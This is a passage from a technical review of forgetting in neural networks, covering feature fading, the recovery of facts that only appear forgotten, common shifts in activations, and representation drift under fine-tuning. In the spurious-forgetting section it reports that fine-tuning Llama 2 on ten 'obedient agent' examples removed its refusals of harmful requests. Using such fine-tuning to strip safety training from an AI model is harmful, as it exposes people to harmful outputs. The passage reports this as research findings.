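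To see when features move, they analysed a model with one linear readout w and the output ŷ(x) = wᵀa(x). It trains on a new task with squared error. Their formula for the average change in a feature vector at each step simplifies to

Δφ_i = −η E[f_i(x)(ŷ(x) − y(x))] w

where η is the learning rate, y(x) is the correct answer and E is the average over the new task's data. A feature that never appears in the new task has f_i(x) = 0 and doesn't move. A feature that does appear moves whenever its presence goes together with errors in the output, even if it is useless for the new task. It always moves along w, so a single readout leaves every perpendicular direction alone. With p readouts and m activations, as few as m − p directions remain safe.

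They then trained a version with 80 features and 20 activations on five tasks in sequence. Forgetting was close to zero when the tasks used separate features. When all tasks shared their features, forgetting was worst, at 36% of the original performance, if a feature's usefulness in one task was unrelated to its usefulness in the next. The table compares the output with a refitted probe in three other cases.

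| Features shared between tasks | Role of shared features in the new task | Lost at the output | Lost at the refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Opposite | 33% | 16% |
| Half | Unrelated | 26% | 12% |
| All | Same | 21% | About 0 |

In the last case, the new task lengthened the feature vectors by about 44%, so the old readout, set for shorter vectors, gave answers that were too large. This was an error because the task was to predict numbers. A classifier would be less affected, since multiplying all its scores by the same factor doesn't change which one is highest. In the first case, the vectors lengthened just as much, but the angles between them also changed, and the refitted probe could not undo the resulting interference.

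### Fading in a vision transformer

For their main experiment, Masip and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes each, with a separate readout for each task, and saved a copy of the network after each one. The features of a real network aren't known in advance, so they estimated them with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that takes the activations of all five copies as input. The crosscoder has one shared set of latents but a separate decoder for each copy, so every latent has five feature vectors to compare. For each task, the researchers followed the five latents that were most predictive of the classes and most used by the readout.

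As accuracy on old tasks fell, these vectors got shorter, but their overlap with other vectors changed little. In a repeat of the experiment with one shared readout, the vectors overlapped more and shortened less. In the first version, earlier layers gained capacity over the sequence of tasks, though Masip and colleagues consider this finding tentative.

They also tested whether realigning the readout would restore the lost accuracy. They built a new classifier for each old task by adding up the latents' current vectors, each weighted by its original importance. This recovered accuracy on the first task, which shared features with the second, but hardly helped with the others. They conclude that fading, rather than misalignment, caused most of the forgetting in this network.

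This conclusion and that of *Lost or Hidden?*, where realignment restored most of the accuracy, come from different tests, so they don't necessarily conflict. Filus and colleagues fitted their map to data, whereas Masip and colleagues built their classifier from estimated vectors without fitting it to the old images. The best linear classifier usually isn't a weighted sum of the relevant feature vectors, because it also has to cancel interference from other features. The result therefore shows only that this readout failed, and a refitted probe might have succeeded. Shrinking all the relevant vectors equally would not change which of two classes a classifier built from them predicts, unless it had a fixed offset, so uneven fading, interference or errors in the crosscoder must also have contributed.

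The crosscoder could also have exaggerated the fading. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the language model Gemma 2 2B before and after training for chat. The standard crosscoder penalises the length of decoder vectors, and they found that this can shrink a vector to zero in one model even when the feature is still present but weaker. Most of the latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model were artefacts of this penalty or of a related fault, in which other latents represent the same feature. Masip and colleagues' training objective includes such a penalty, and they had not yet tested how much their results depend on the crosscoder. The penalty can't explain all of their results, since the vectors lengthened after the second task.

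Gu and colleagues found signs of fading without using an autoencoder. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 ten classes at a time and measured how much its activations for all classes seen so far varied in each direction. When the network trained on all of those classes together, the number of directions it needed for classification grew from about 10 for ten classes to about 80 for a hundred, out of 512. Under plain sequential training, the number of directions with large variance did not grow, which suggests that the variance along old directions shrank as the network added new ones.

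## Language models that lose facts and recover them

Because a language model answers in words, one can look for knowledge it seems to have lost by changing the question, which is simpler than mapping its activations or refitting a classifier. In 2023, Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan reported that a different prompt could restore abilities that a model appeared to have lost in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and usually narrower set of examples. They suggested that fine-tuning leaves the old abilities in place but biases the model towards using the new ones. Kotha and colleagues tested this explanation on synthetic data and small transformers, as Sun, Yang and colleagues note in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024).

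Sun and colleagues looked for the same effect in models with up to 13 billion parameters, which they trained on one language task after another. After learning to sort questions by topic, one model answered "Health and Wellness" when asked whether one sentence followed from another. For each old task, the researchers took 100 examples that a model had got right before the later training and wrong after it. For each example, an algorithm searched for a meaningless string that, when added to the prompt, made the correct answer or the opening of a correct explanation more likely. With these strings, the models got more than 90% of the examples right.

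This result is weaker evidence than it looks. The strings are gibberish, but the search chose them to produce the right answer to each example, and several of the tasks have only two or three possible answers. The same search might succeed on a model that had never learned the task, or find strings that produce a wrong answer just as easily. Testing either possibility would show how much of the 90% reflects surviving knowledge.

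### Invented people and a recovery test

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a test that a model is less likely to pass by chance. They introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for a loss of performance that further training can reverse without reteaching the knowledge.

The researchers' interest began with Llama 2 7B, a chat model that refused every harmful request in a standard test. Training it for ten steps on ten examples of acting as an "absolutely obedient agent" reduced its refusal rate to almost zero. Training it on ten examples of refusals to other harmful requests then brought the rate back to about 99%. It seemed implausible that the first ten examples had erased the effect of extensive safety training. But a model could also pass this test by learning to refuse everything, so recovered refusals are weaker evidence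 of stored knowledge than recovered facts are.

For a cleaner test, Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They chose these at random, except that the city of work depended on the employer. A model with random initial weights first trained on short biographies of 100,000 of these people. The old task was then to answer questions about people from the biographies, such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?" The model had already seen the facts in the biographies, so this task mainly taught it to answer questions with them. The new task was to answer the same kinds of question about 20,000 people it had never encountered.

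Accuracy on the old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of the new task, which lasted 62,500 steps. To test whether the model had lost the facts, the researchers saved copies of it throughout training. They fine-tuned each copy for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, whose answers were not in the fine-tuning data. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% in copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% in the copy from the end of the new task.

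Using invented people avoids the main objection to refitted probes in the image experiments, which was that a probe can use general features to identify a class the network never learned. A model can't infer an invented person's birthday from general knowledge, so if it had really lost these facts, it would have scored close to zero after the retraining. Its 96% score must come almost entirely from facts that survived in the weights.

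As with savings, the test doesn't show where the surviving facts were, or whether a linear probe could have read them from the activations before the recovery. The recovery also required a lot of data, since half of the old questions covered at least 25,000 people.

The 150-step figure depends on the training settings. With lower learning rates, the drop came after 600 or 1,000 steps, and with a simpler optimiser it came after several thousand. When each new task covered only 20 or 200 people, there was little forgetting of any kind. Zheng and colleagues think the model could adapt to such small tasks without large changes to its weights.

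### Task alignment and the lower layers

Zheng and colleagues summarise their explanation in an equation:

task performance = task alignment + underlying knowledge

Task alignment is the model's ability to apply its stored knowledge to a particular task. In the biography experiment, performance fell to about 10% while knowledge stayed almost complete. Despite the plus sign, then, knowledge and alignment behave more like factors in a product, where a low value of either can bring the result close to zero.

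To find where alignment was lost, Zheng and colleagues compared the directions in which each phase of training changed the weights. They measured an angle that is near 0 degrees when two phases changed a layer's weights within the same set of directions, and near 90 degrees when the directions were unrelated. In the first 150 steps of training on the new task, the weights changed within nearly the same set of directions as they had during training on the old task, and error on the old task rose sharply. The researchers conclude that these steps mostly undid the old alignment. In later steps the directions were very different, especially in the layers nearest the input and in the input embeddings, which turn each word or word fragment into a list of numbers. The researchers therefore attribute the loss of alignment mainly to the bottom layers.

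If that is right, freezing the bottom layers while training on the new task should preserve performance on the old one. The table shows the final accuracy on both tasks.

| Training on the new task | Old task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| Bottom 8 layers frozen | 39.7% | 99.9% |
| Bottom 7 layers frozen, training stopped early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
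| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 50% of the old data | 80.6% | 99.9% |

Freezing worked much better than the other methods that stored no old data. But its 44% is less than half of what the recovery test found in the plainly trained model, so most of the surviving facts remained inaccessible.

Results on larger models depended on how many layers the researchers froze. The ten "obedient agent" examples made Llama 2 comply with almost 100% of harmful requests when no layers were frozen, 80% when three were frozen, and only 1% when the bottom six were frozen. In a sequence of tasks that edited a model's factual knowledge, freezing one layer after the first task raised the success rate from 62% to 71%, but freezing six layers throughout lowered it to 51%, probably because the model could no longer learn the new facts well.

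In resetting experiments on image classifiers, Ramasesh and colleagues found most of the damage in the top layers instead. This doesn't seem to depend on giving each task its own readout. In another experiment, both tasks used the same broad categories but the second had different kinds of image within each, and the upper layers' activations again changed most. Replay and elastic weight consolidation reduced forgetting mainly by keeping those activations steady.

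The two sets of results are hard to compare because the groups ran different tests. Zheng and colleagues inferred the role of the bottom layers from the directions of weight changes and from freezing. Freezing any group of layers reduces how much of the network can change, so freezing the same number of top layers would be a useful comparison. Resetting the bottom layers after the new task would be closer to the image experiments. Zheng and colleagues' mathematical argument doesn't settle the role of the bottom layers either, because it covers only a stack of purely linear layers and gives an upper limit on how far the output can shift. Reducing that limit need not reduce forgetting.

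There may also be a real difference between image classifiers and language models. The lowest layers of an image classifier detect simple patterns that almost any photograph contains, so they need to change little for a new task. In a language model, the wording of the question and the person's name both enter through the lowest layers, and a small change there can alter the input to every later layer.

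### Facts that return on their own

Zheng and colleagues had to retrain their model on old questions to bring the old facts back. Palit and colleagues found a case in which old facts returned while the model trained only on new ones.

They also used invented biographies, but controlled which answers the old and new people had in common. For each attribute, such as birthplace or employer, they split the list of possible answers at random into two halves. The 2,000 people in group A had answers from the first half, and the 2,000 in group B from the second. They trained a small transformer on both groups together until it recalled everything, then trained it on 500 new people with no replay.

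When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both old groups declined slowly and steadily. When they came only from the second half, recall of group B hardly changed at first, but recall of group A fell sharply well before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as the model learned them, and then declined slowly. In a version of the transformer with the usual feedforward layers, recall of group A fell to 53% after 30 steps, rose to 93% and later declined to 75%. In a version without those layers, which Palit and colleagues used for most of their analysis, the same recall fell to 12%.

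Even at that low point, the correct answer still had the highest score among the answers in its own half for 86% of the facts about group A. The model was giving higher scores to answers from the other half, rather than confusing the old people with one another.

### Why the old facts move together

To explain the three phases, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler network that stores each fact as a key and a value. The key stands for a question about a particular person, and the value is the answer. The key for fact i is

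k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

The vector μ is the same for every fact and represents what the questions have in common, such as their wording. The vector e_i points in a random direction and is specific to fact i. Both have length 1, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys share. The network multiplies the key by a weight matrix W₁ to get a hidden state, h_i = W₁k_i. It then rescales the hidden state to a fixed length (normalization) and multiplies the result by a second matrix, the readout, to get a score for each possible answer.

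Suppose the network trains on n new facts. For a new fact b, let δ_b be the direction in which moving its hidden state would increase its error fastest. Gradient descent changes W₁ so that h_b moves the opposite way. But W₁ also produces the hidden states of the old facts, so they move too. With a learning rate of η, one training step changes the hidden state of an old fact a by

Δh_a = −(η/n) Σ_b (k_b · k_a) δ_b

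Each new fact therefore pushes on each old one in proportion to the overlap of their keys, k_b · k_a. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so almost all of the overlap comes from the shared vector μ and is close to α. Palit and colleagues used 128 dimensions and α = 0.5, which makes the overlap between an old key and a new one 0.5, give or take about 0.08. Every old hidden state then moves in almost the same way:

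Δh_a ≈ −ηα δ̄

where δ̄ is the average of δ_b over the new facts.

This average is not close to zero because the new facts all have answers in the second half of the list, so they push in related directions. At the start of fine-tuning, the network spreads probability for unfamiliar keys over both halves, and training on each new fact shifts probability towards the second half. The pushes towards particular answers within that half differ from fact to fact and largely cancel.

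Ignoring normalization, the result is a common shift that changes the answer scores by the same amounts for every old fact and raises the scores of answers in the second half. Group A's answers are in the first half, so their scores fall behind. At the lowest point, the simple network recalled only 17% of group A's facts, although for 93% of them the correct answer still ranked first within its own half. Group B's facts survive because their answers are in the second half.

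When the new answers came from both halves, the old hidden states still moved together and almost as far. But this movement pushed the scores towards one half only a tenth as strongly, so recall of the old facts declined gradually and never collapsed.

### Why the shift shrinks again

The recovery depends on normalization. Suppose a hidden state has a shared part of length s in the direction of the shift, and a perpendicular part of length σ that distinguishes the fact from others. Normalization fixes the state's total length, so the individual part's length becomes σ/√(s² + σ²) of that total. If σ is 1 and s grows from 0 to 3, this fraction falls from 1 to 0.32.

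At first, shrinking the individual parts reduces the error on the new facts, because those parts lead to confident wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts, their individual parts lead to the right answers, and shrinking those parts increases the error. Gradient descent then reduces the shift. Because the hidden states of old and new facts share the shift, reducing it also restores the influence of the old facts' individual parts on the output.

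Palit and colleagues express this in an equation for the growth of the shift, which assumes that s and σ are the same for all new facts:

ds/dt = α√d × σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here d is the number of dimensions. γ_sh measures how much the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the network's current predictions, and γ_ind measures the same for the individual parts. Whether the shift grows or shrinks depends only on the sign of σγ_sh − sγ_ind.

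Early in fine-tuning, γ_sh is positive and γ_ind is negative, so the shift grows. Once the network's guesses have moved to the correct half, γ_sh is close to zero because the shared direction doesn't distinguish between answers within that half. When γ_ind becomes positive, the shift begins to shrink towards the small value σγ_sh/γ_ind. Without normalization, the equation reduces to ds/dt = αγ_sh, which has no term to reverse the shift once the new facts are learned. In simulations without normalization, the collapse was permanent.

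The recovery comes late because the model learns individual facts slowly. The error on one new fact affects that fact's hidden state with a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of new facts, while the component the errors share affects every hidden state with a weight of α. With n = 128 and α = 0.5, the shared component has 64 times the weight.

### Why erosion lasts

The small differences between overlaps, which the approximation ignores, cause the lasting damage. They push each old hidden state in a different direction, by an amount that depends on chance similarities between keys. Nothing in the equations pulls the old hidden states back, so these changes accumulate as long as the new facts still produce errors. When the simple network got a fact about group A wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as it gave the answer to a randomly chosen new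 fact.

Recovery is incomplete for other reasons too. The shift stops shrinking as the errors on the new facts disappear, so some of it remains. The readout also becomes biased towards the new answers, and nothing reverses this bias. Freezing the readout during fine-tuning raised the recovered accuracy from 56% to 61%.

Preventing the shift doesn't prevent erosion. When Palit and colleagues removed the shared part of the change to W₁ at every training step, recall of the old facts never collapsed, but after 5,000 steps it was slightly lower than without the intervention (45% compared with 51%). Replay also helped less with erosion than with the collapse. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised recall of the others at the lowest point from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%. Replay counteracts the shift that all old facts share, which fits Hinton and Plaut's finding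 that rehearsing some old pairings improves the rest, but it can do little about changes specific to facts that aren't replayed.

### Removing the shift from a transformer

The transformer trained on biographies provides stronger evidence than the simple network, which was built to show the effect. Palit and colleagues measured how the transformer's activations just before the readout changed for old facts. For each attribute, they treated the average change across all of group A's facts as the common shift, and the rest of each fact's change as specific to that fact. The common shift grew quickly, was largest around the time recall was lowest, and then partly shrank. The fact-specific changes grew more slowly but eventually became larger than the common shift.

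Because the readout is linear, a common shift in the activations adds the same amounts to the answer scores of all old facts about an attribute, so the researchers could subtract its effect from the scores. Subtracting it removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. In the transformer with feedforward layers, recall at the lowest point rose from 53% to 99%.

With only the common change kept, recall still collapsed and recovered, but the collapse was shallower than in the real model. The common change brings many old facts close to the point where the model stops recalling them, and the fact-specific changes then push them past it. In the transformer with feedforward layers, the fact-specific changes accounted for more of the loss in recall, although they caused no collapse by themselves. The slow part of the decline matters more over longer training, and *Two Timescales of Forgetting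 in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that representations deteriorate only after much longer fine-tuning.

The timing also fits the explanation. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the low point from step 34 to as late as step 100, but at each low point the model had learned 36 to 44% of the new facts. With 125 new people instead of 500, however, the model had learned 89% of the new facts before the old ones began to return, so the percentage isn't a universal threshold. In the simple network, the shift always peaked when γ_ind turned positive, however many new facts there were.

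Palit and colleagues restored one type of weight at a time to its earlier values to find which weights produced the shift. In the transformer without feedforward layers, restoring the attention weights that write information into the activations removed 84% of the shift. Restoring the weights that decide which words the model attends to removed 11%, and restoring the input embeddings removed 2%. The input embeddings therefore had a much smaller role here than Zheng and colleagues gave them. But the comparison groups weights by type, not by depth, so it doesn't show whether the bottom layers produced the shift.

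Palit and colleagues suggest that the common shift may be one concrete form of the lost task alignment that Zheng and colleagues described. The shift probably doesn't fully explain the collapse in the earlier study. Zheng and colleagues drew the old and new people's answers from the same lists, and when Palit and colleagues did this, their transformer forgot slowly, without a collapse. Other differences between the experiments might matter too, particularly that Zheng and colleagues' model learned facts from biographies and only later learned to answer questions, so it had a separate skill to lose.

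### Old facts in OLMo 2 1B

A pretrained language model learns its facts from ordinary text, so they aren't sorted into neat groups. Palit and colleagues tested OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on 422 real facts about topics such as manufacturers, headquarters and citizenship. It recalled 87% of them before fine-tuning. They then trained it on one of two kinds of new facts. In both kinds, no answer began with the same word or word fragment as an answer to an old fact.

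Some of the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages, so a person's name gave no clue to the answer. Other facts were about real products and their manufacturers, where the kind of product offers a hint, since a car model, for example, probably comes from a carmaker.

With invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then declined again. With real products, recall never recovered and kept declining even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to the hints. With invented people, the shared direction stops being useful once the model favours the right group of answers. With real products, it still helps the model choose within that group, so training puts no pressure on the model to reverse the shift. The similarities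 that help a model learn new facts faster may therefore also keep it from recovering the old ones.

Palit and colleagues tested whether a shift was hiding the old facts by editing the weights. Singular value decomposition splits the change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix into components, each of which maps one direction in the layer's input to one direction in its output. If all new facts push in a common direction, the largest component should consist mostly of that push. The researchers removed the largest component from the change to each of 112 weight matrices and, as a control, subtracted random components of the same size. The table shows recall at step 80, when recall of invented people was lowest, and later in training.

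| New facts | Step | Old facts, no edit | Old facts, largest component removed | Old facts, random component removed | New facts, no edit | New facts, largest component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

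Removing the largest component of the changes in the weights restored most of the lost recall, even for real products, where training alone never did. The random edit had no effect. The removed component accounted for only about 15% of the squared size of a typical weight change.

But restored recall isn't enough to show that the old facts were merely hidden. Removing the entire change made by fine-tuning would bring back the original model and its old facts, even if fine-tuning had erased them. The edit also removed part of what the model had just learned, so it might have worked largely by returning the model to an earlier point in training. The random control can't rule this out, because removing a random component undoes almost none of the change.

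Palit and colleagues therefore compared the edited model with an earlier, unedited version that knew as many new facts. For real products at step 400, the edited model recalled 79% of the old facts and 66% of the new ones. The earlier version recalled 72% of the old facts when it had learned 66% of the new ones, so the edit improved recall of old facts by only 7 points over that version, compared with 24 points over the unedited model at step 400. At two lower levels of new knowledge, the advantage over the matching earlier version was 7 and 15 points. The edit does more than rewind training, but much of the improvement in the table could come from rewinding. Scaling down the whole change, or removing its second-largest component, would show more clearly how much the largest component differs from the rest.

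Palit and colleagues acknowledge that their simple network is deliberately extreme. They say that recovery driven by normalization is probably weaker on real data, although the collapse may be more general. They studied only one pretrained model. The two kinds of new fact also differed in other ways besides whether the subject hinted at the answer, so the hints may not explain why only one kind allowed recovery.

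### What a common shift would do to a fixed classifier

Palit and colleagues measured whether models recalled facts, and did not test probes. The following is an inference from their account about what would happen to a linear classifier trained before the fine-tuning and then kept unchanged.

Such a classifier gives an activation h the score w · h + c, where w holds its weights and c is a fixed offset. If fine-tuning adds the same vector v to every activation, every score changes by w · v. This change is zero if v is perpendicular to w; otherwise, only the threshold is wrong, as in the two-dimensional shift example. One could estimate v without labels by running a sample of old inputs through both versions of the model and averaging the change in their activations. With more than two classes, the shift can also change which class scores highest, because each class has its own weights and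 its score changes by a different amount. This happened to group A's answers at the model's own readout.

Subtracting the average change would not always be enough. Normalization also shrinks the individual parts of the activations, which became about a third shorter in the simple network at the low point. If they all shrink equally, the scores keep their order, but the best threshold may move. The shift may also differ between kinds of input. Palit and colleagues calculated it separately for each attribute, so a single correction might not suit a classifier that handles questions about both birthplaces and employers. Changes specific to individual facts are worse because they can reorder the scores, and then no new threshold can restore the classifier's accuracy.

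The model's answers would be a poor guide to whether the classifier still works. In the simple network, recall never collapsed when the new answers came from both halves of the list, yet the old hidden states shifted almost as far as when it did collapse. A classifier sensitive to that shift could fail while the model still answered most old questions correctly. Where recall did collapse, the shift later shrank, so the same classifier might fail at step 50 and work again a few hundred steps later.

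## Long training on narrower text: outputs change first, representations later

Palit and colleagues trained their models on new facts, but further training can also change a model's output without teaching it anything new, if the new text uses only part of what the model already knows. For instance, a model trained further on formal prose will soon stop producing slang. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yilin Luo, Jin Hwa Lee, Andrew Saxe and Antonio Sclocchi found that the unused patterns quickly disappeared from a model's output during this kind of training, but the representations behind them lasted far longer before deteriorating.

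### A grammar with synonyms

Most of the experiments used an artificial language, because researchers who write the grammar know the hidden structure of every sequence. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced this kind of grammar as the Random Hierarchy Model. A sequence grows from one hidden symbol, which expands into a pair of lower-level symbols. Each of these expands into another pair, and so on down to the tokens that the model sees. Every symbol has several possible expansions, or synonyms, and no pair belongs to two different symbols. In this small invented example, each symbol has two:

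| Symbol | Kept rule | Deleted rule |
|---|---|---|
| X | P Q | Q P |
| P | a b | c a |
| Q | b c | a a |

One of the eight sequences that X can produce is "c a b c":

```
        X
      /   \
     P     Q
    / \   / \
   c   a b   c
```

Here X and Q use kept rules and P uses a deleted one. Replacing "c a" with its synonym "a b" changes two tokens but nothing higher in the tree. With only the kept rules, X can produce only "a b b c".

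The real grammar had four levels of rules, 24 symbols at each level and, in the main version, six expansions per symbol. It allowed about 11 trillion sequences, each 16 tokens long. Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million weights to predict the next token for a million steps, with 128 new sequences per step. They then deleted half of each symbol's expansions and continued training on sequences from the remaining rules for up to 10 million steps. The reduced grammar still allowed about 344 million sequences, all possible under the original grammar. The model therefore had no new rules to learn, but none of the later sequences used the deleted ones.

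During pretraining, the model learned the bottom rules first. The second level took roughly 36 times as much data as the first, and each higher level took about six times as much as the one below. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024) relates this order to correlations between tokens, which weaken with distance, so a model needs more data to detect deeper structure. By the end of pretraining, the model gave synonyms almost the same activations. Cagnetta and colleagues had found the same in networks that learned to classify such sequences.

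### Testing what the model writes and what it represents

Luo and colleagues saved copies of the model throughout the further training. To measure its output, they had each copy generate sequences, reconstructed the trees with the full grammar, and calculated the share of expansions at each level that used a deleted rule. This share starts at about 50% because they had deleted half of the rules.

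To test whether the model still treated a deleted rule like its synonyms, they took a sequence x that used only kept rules and swapped one expansion for a deleted synonym. In the example above, this could turn "a b b c" into "c a b c". They compared the activations for the original sequence and the altered one, Rx:

q = (1/d) E[ĥ(x) · ĥ(Rx)]

Here ĥ is the list of d activations at the second-to-last token, each rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the original sequences. E is the average over sequences and swaps. If the swap makes no difference, q is 1. For comparison, the researchers replaced the hidden symbol itself with a different one. If q falls to the level of this comparison, the model distinguishes a deleted rule from its synonyms as strongly as it distinguishes different symbols.

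Another test measured whether the model could still use deleted rules in context. The model had to predict the last token of a sequence in which every symbol above that token used a kept rule and all other symbols used deleted ones. The new training still encourages the right prediction, but the model can make it reliably only if it can interpret the deleted rules in the earlier tokens.

Finally, they trained linear probes to identify a hidden symbol from the activations. They refitted the probes at every checkpoint, using 4,096 training sequences for each symbol position. The probes' training sequences used only kept rules, but in the test sequences the probed symbol used a deleted rule. A probe can therefore succeed only if the model represents the deleted rule the same way as its kept synonyms. The researchers fitted one probe at the input embeddings and one after each layer, and reported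 the highest accuracy.

This design avoids the main weakness of the image experiments, where a probe could recognise airplanes using features the network learned from other classes. The grammar's rules are random, so a network can't infer from "a b" that "c a" also stands for P. If the network doesn't know the deleted rules, a probe should score close to chance, about 4%.

A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret because the deleted rules may have become unreadable, or they may only have moved away from their synonyms. In the second case, a probe trained on examples of deleted rules could still read them. Both q and the probe compare sequences within the same copy of the model, so neither would change if all the activations rotated together. So even a perfect score would not show that a probe trained and frozen before the further training still works.

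### Quick suppression and slow loss

At every level, the share of deleted rules in the output fell from about half to almost zero. This suppression did not reverse as training continued, unlike the collapse that Palit and colleagues traced to a common shift. The model produced some ungrammatical sequences at first, but these became rare, which indicates that it had switched to the kept rules.

The model suppressed bottom-level rules first. The time it took to suppress a rule at level ℓ was roughly proportional to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of expansions that each symbol keeps. With k = 3, each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below it, a much smaller increase than in pretraining. Luo and colleagues suggest that the model adapts faster because it can reuse the hidden structure it has already learned.

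They explain the order of suppression by how much the deletion changes the correct probabilities. At the bottom level, the deletion cuts a token's possible partners from about six to three. The probability of each remaining partner rises from 1/6 to 1/3, and that of each deleted partner falls to zero. Higher up, several further choices separate the rule from the next token, and their effects partly cancel. The probability of any particular token therefore changes less, which makes the training error signal weaker.

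The calculation assumes that only a linear readout changes while the features beneath it stay fixed. To test this assumption, the researchers trained a simplified version of the model in which the output depends linearly on the weight changes. The simplified model began to suppress bottom-level rules at the same time as the real model but took longer to suppress higher-level ones. Suppression at the higher levels therefore also involves changes in the backbone, even though the real model still gives synonyms nearly the same representation.

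After the deleted rules had vanished from the output, q stayed close to 1. It began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training, at about the same time for all three levels tested. The model's ability to use deleted rules in context declined then too. That ability had stayed nearly as good as the grammar allows while the model was assigning ever lower probability to the deleted rules.

The same delay appeared in what the model generated. The researchers gave it the first half of a sequence from the full grammar and had it write the second half. Once suppression was complete, nearly every rule within the second half was a kept one, even when the first half contained deleted rules. But the second half usually fit the first, so the model must have interpreted the deleted rules correctly. Much later in training, the second half often did not fit when the first half contained deleted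 rules, though this almost never happened otherwise.

Representations lasted longer in the models for grammars with eight or ten expansions per symbol. But these models had also trained ten times as long beforehand and had larger weights, so the size of the grammar may not be the reason.

### Why the learning rate affects the two times differently

Luo and colleagues attribute the quick change to the average gradient and the slow change to noise. Each training step uses a small random batch of sequences, so its gradient differs from the average over all possible sequences. The average gradient pushes the weights in a consistent direction until the output fits the new text. After that, the random differences between batches keep moving the weights.

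The optimiser, Adam, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. A weight therefore moves by roughly the learning rate η at each step, even if its gradients have become very small. If t steps all point the same way, the weight moves by about ηt. If their directions are random, they partly cancel, and it moves by about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a distance D is then

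consistent steps: t = D/η

random steps: t = (D/η)²

Cutting the learning rate to a third makes the first of these times three times as long and the second nine times as long. With invented starting values, the effect looks like this:

| Learning rate | Steps until the output changes | Steps until representations deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| η | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| η/3 | 3,000 | 900,000 |

The researchers tested the prediction with learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.00003. The curves for the share of deleted rules coincided when plotted against step number times learning rate, while those for q and for probe accuracy coincided when plotted against step number times the square of the learning rate. Late in training, the distance between the weights and their pretrained values grew roughly as √t, as it would in a random walk.

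A lower learning rate therefore preserves more, even if training continues until the output has changed as much as it would at a higher rate. Three times as many steps, each a third as large, produce only about 58% (1/√3) of the random movement. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit in the output when they trained small English models on Spanish. Lower learning rates reduced the damage to English but required proportionally more steps, and lowering the rate below a certain point brought little further benefit. This would be expected if small steps remove the effect of noise but not the effect of the average gradient.

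Earlier theory also predicts two timescales. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) predicts that Adam takes on the order of 1/η steps to reach a set of equally good solutions, then moves among them over about 1/η² steps. Noise also biases this slow movement towards solutions where the error changes less when the weights change, so the 1/η² law alone doesn't show that the movement is undirected. The growth of the distance as √t is better evidence for that, because steady movement in one direction would make the distance grow in proportion to t.

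*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) shows how representations can move while the output stays correct. A linear network learned to reproduce its input. Random changes in its first layer then rotated the activations, and matching changes in its second layer cancelled the effect on the output. Activations moved more slowly for inputs that were shown frequently. In the grammar experiment, the deleted rules never appeared in training, so no error signal kept their representations close to those of their synonyms as the weights changed.

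### Removing the push and adding a pull

Ordinary training keeps reducing the probability of deleted rules even when it is already tiny, and this continued suppression might eventually damage their representations. To test this, Luo and colleagues changed the training objective so that it ignored any wrong token whose probability was less than about 1/3,000 of the most likely token's. The share of deleted rules in the output then levelled off at a small value. But q and probe accuracy fell just as they had under ordinary training, so continued suppression did not cause their decline.

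This removes one important part of the average gradient, although the researchers describe it as removing the average gradient and leaving only the noise. The objective could still have pushed the weights consistently in other ways, for example by refining the probabilities of the kept rules. The test therefore rules out the most obvious alternative to noise, but not all alternatives.

Weight decay moves the weights further from their pretrained values. With strength λ, learning rate η and no other updates, it would shrink the weights to about 37% of their starting size after 1/(ηλ) steps. When this time was shorter than the time noise needed to degrade the representations, they deteriorated after roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. When it was longer, weight decay made them deteriorate only slightly earlier. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical λ for language models. At the grammar experiment's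 usual learning rate of 0.0001, 1/(ηλ) would then be 100,000 steps.

Weight decay also limits how much a lower learning rate can protect the representations. Cutting the rate to a third makes noise take nine times as long to damage them, but weight decay only three times as long. At a low enough learning rate, weight decay will therefore damage them first.

The researchers got the opposite effect by moving each weight a fraction ηλ of the way back to its pretrained value at every step. A weak pull towards the old weights delayed the loss of representations, and a strong one kept probe accuracy close to 100% for the whole run. The output still changed just as quickly and stayed changed, and it contained only slightly more deleted rules than without the pull. Suppressing the old output therefore requires moving the weights only a little, and the later damage to the representations is avoidable.

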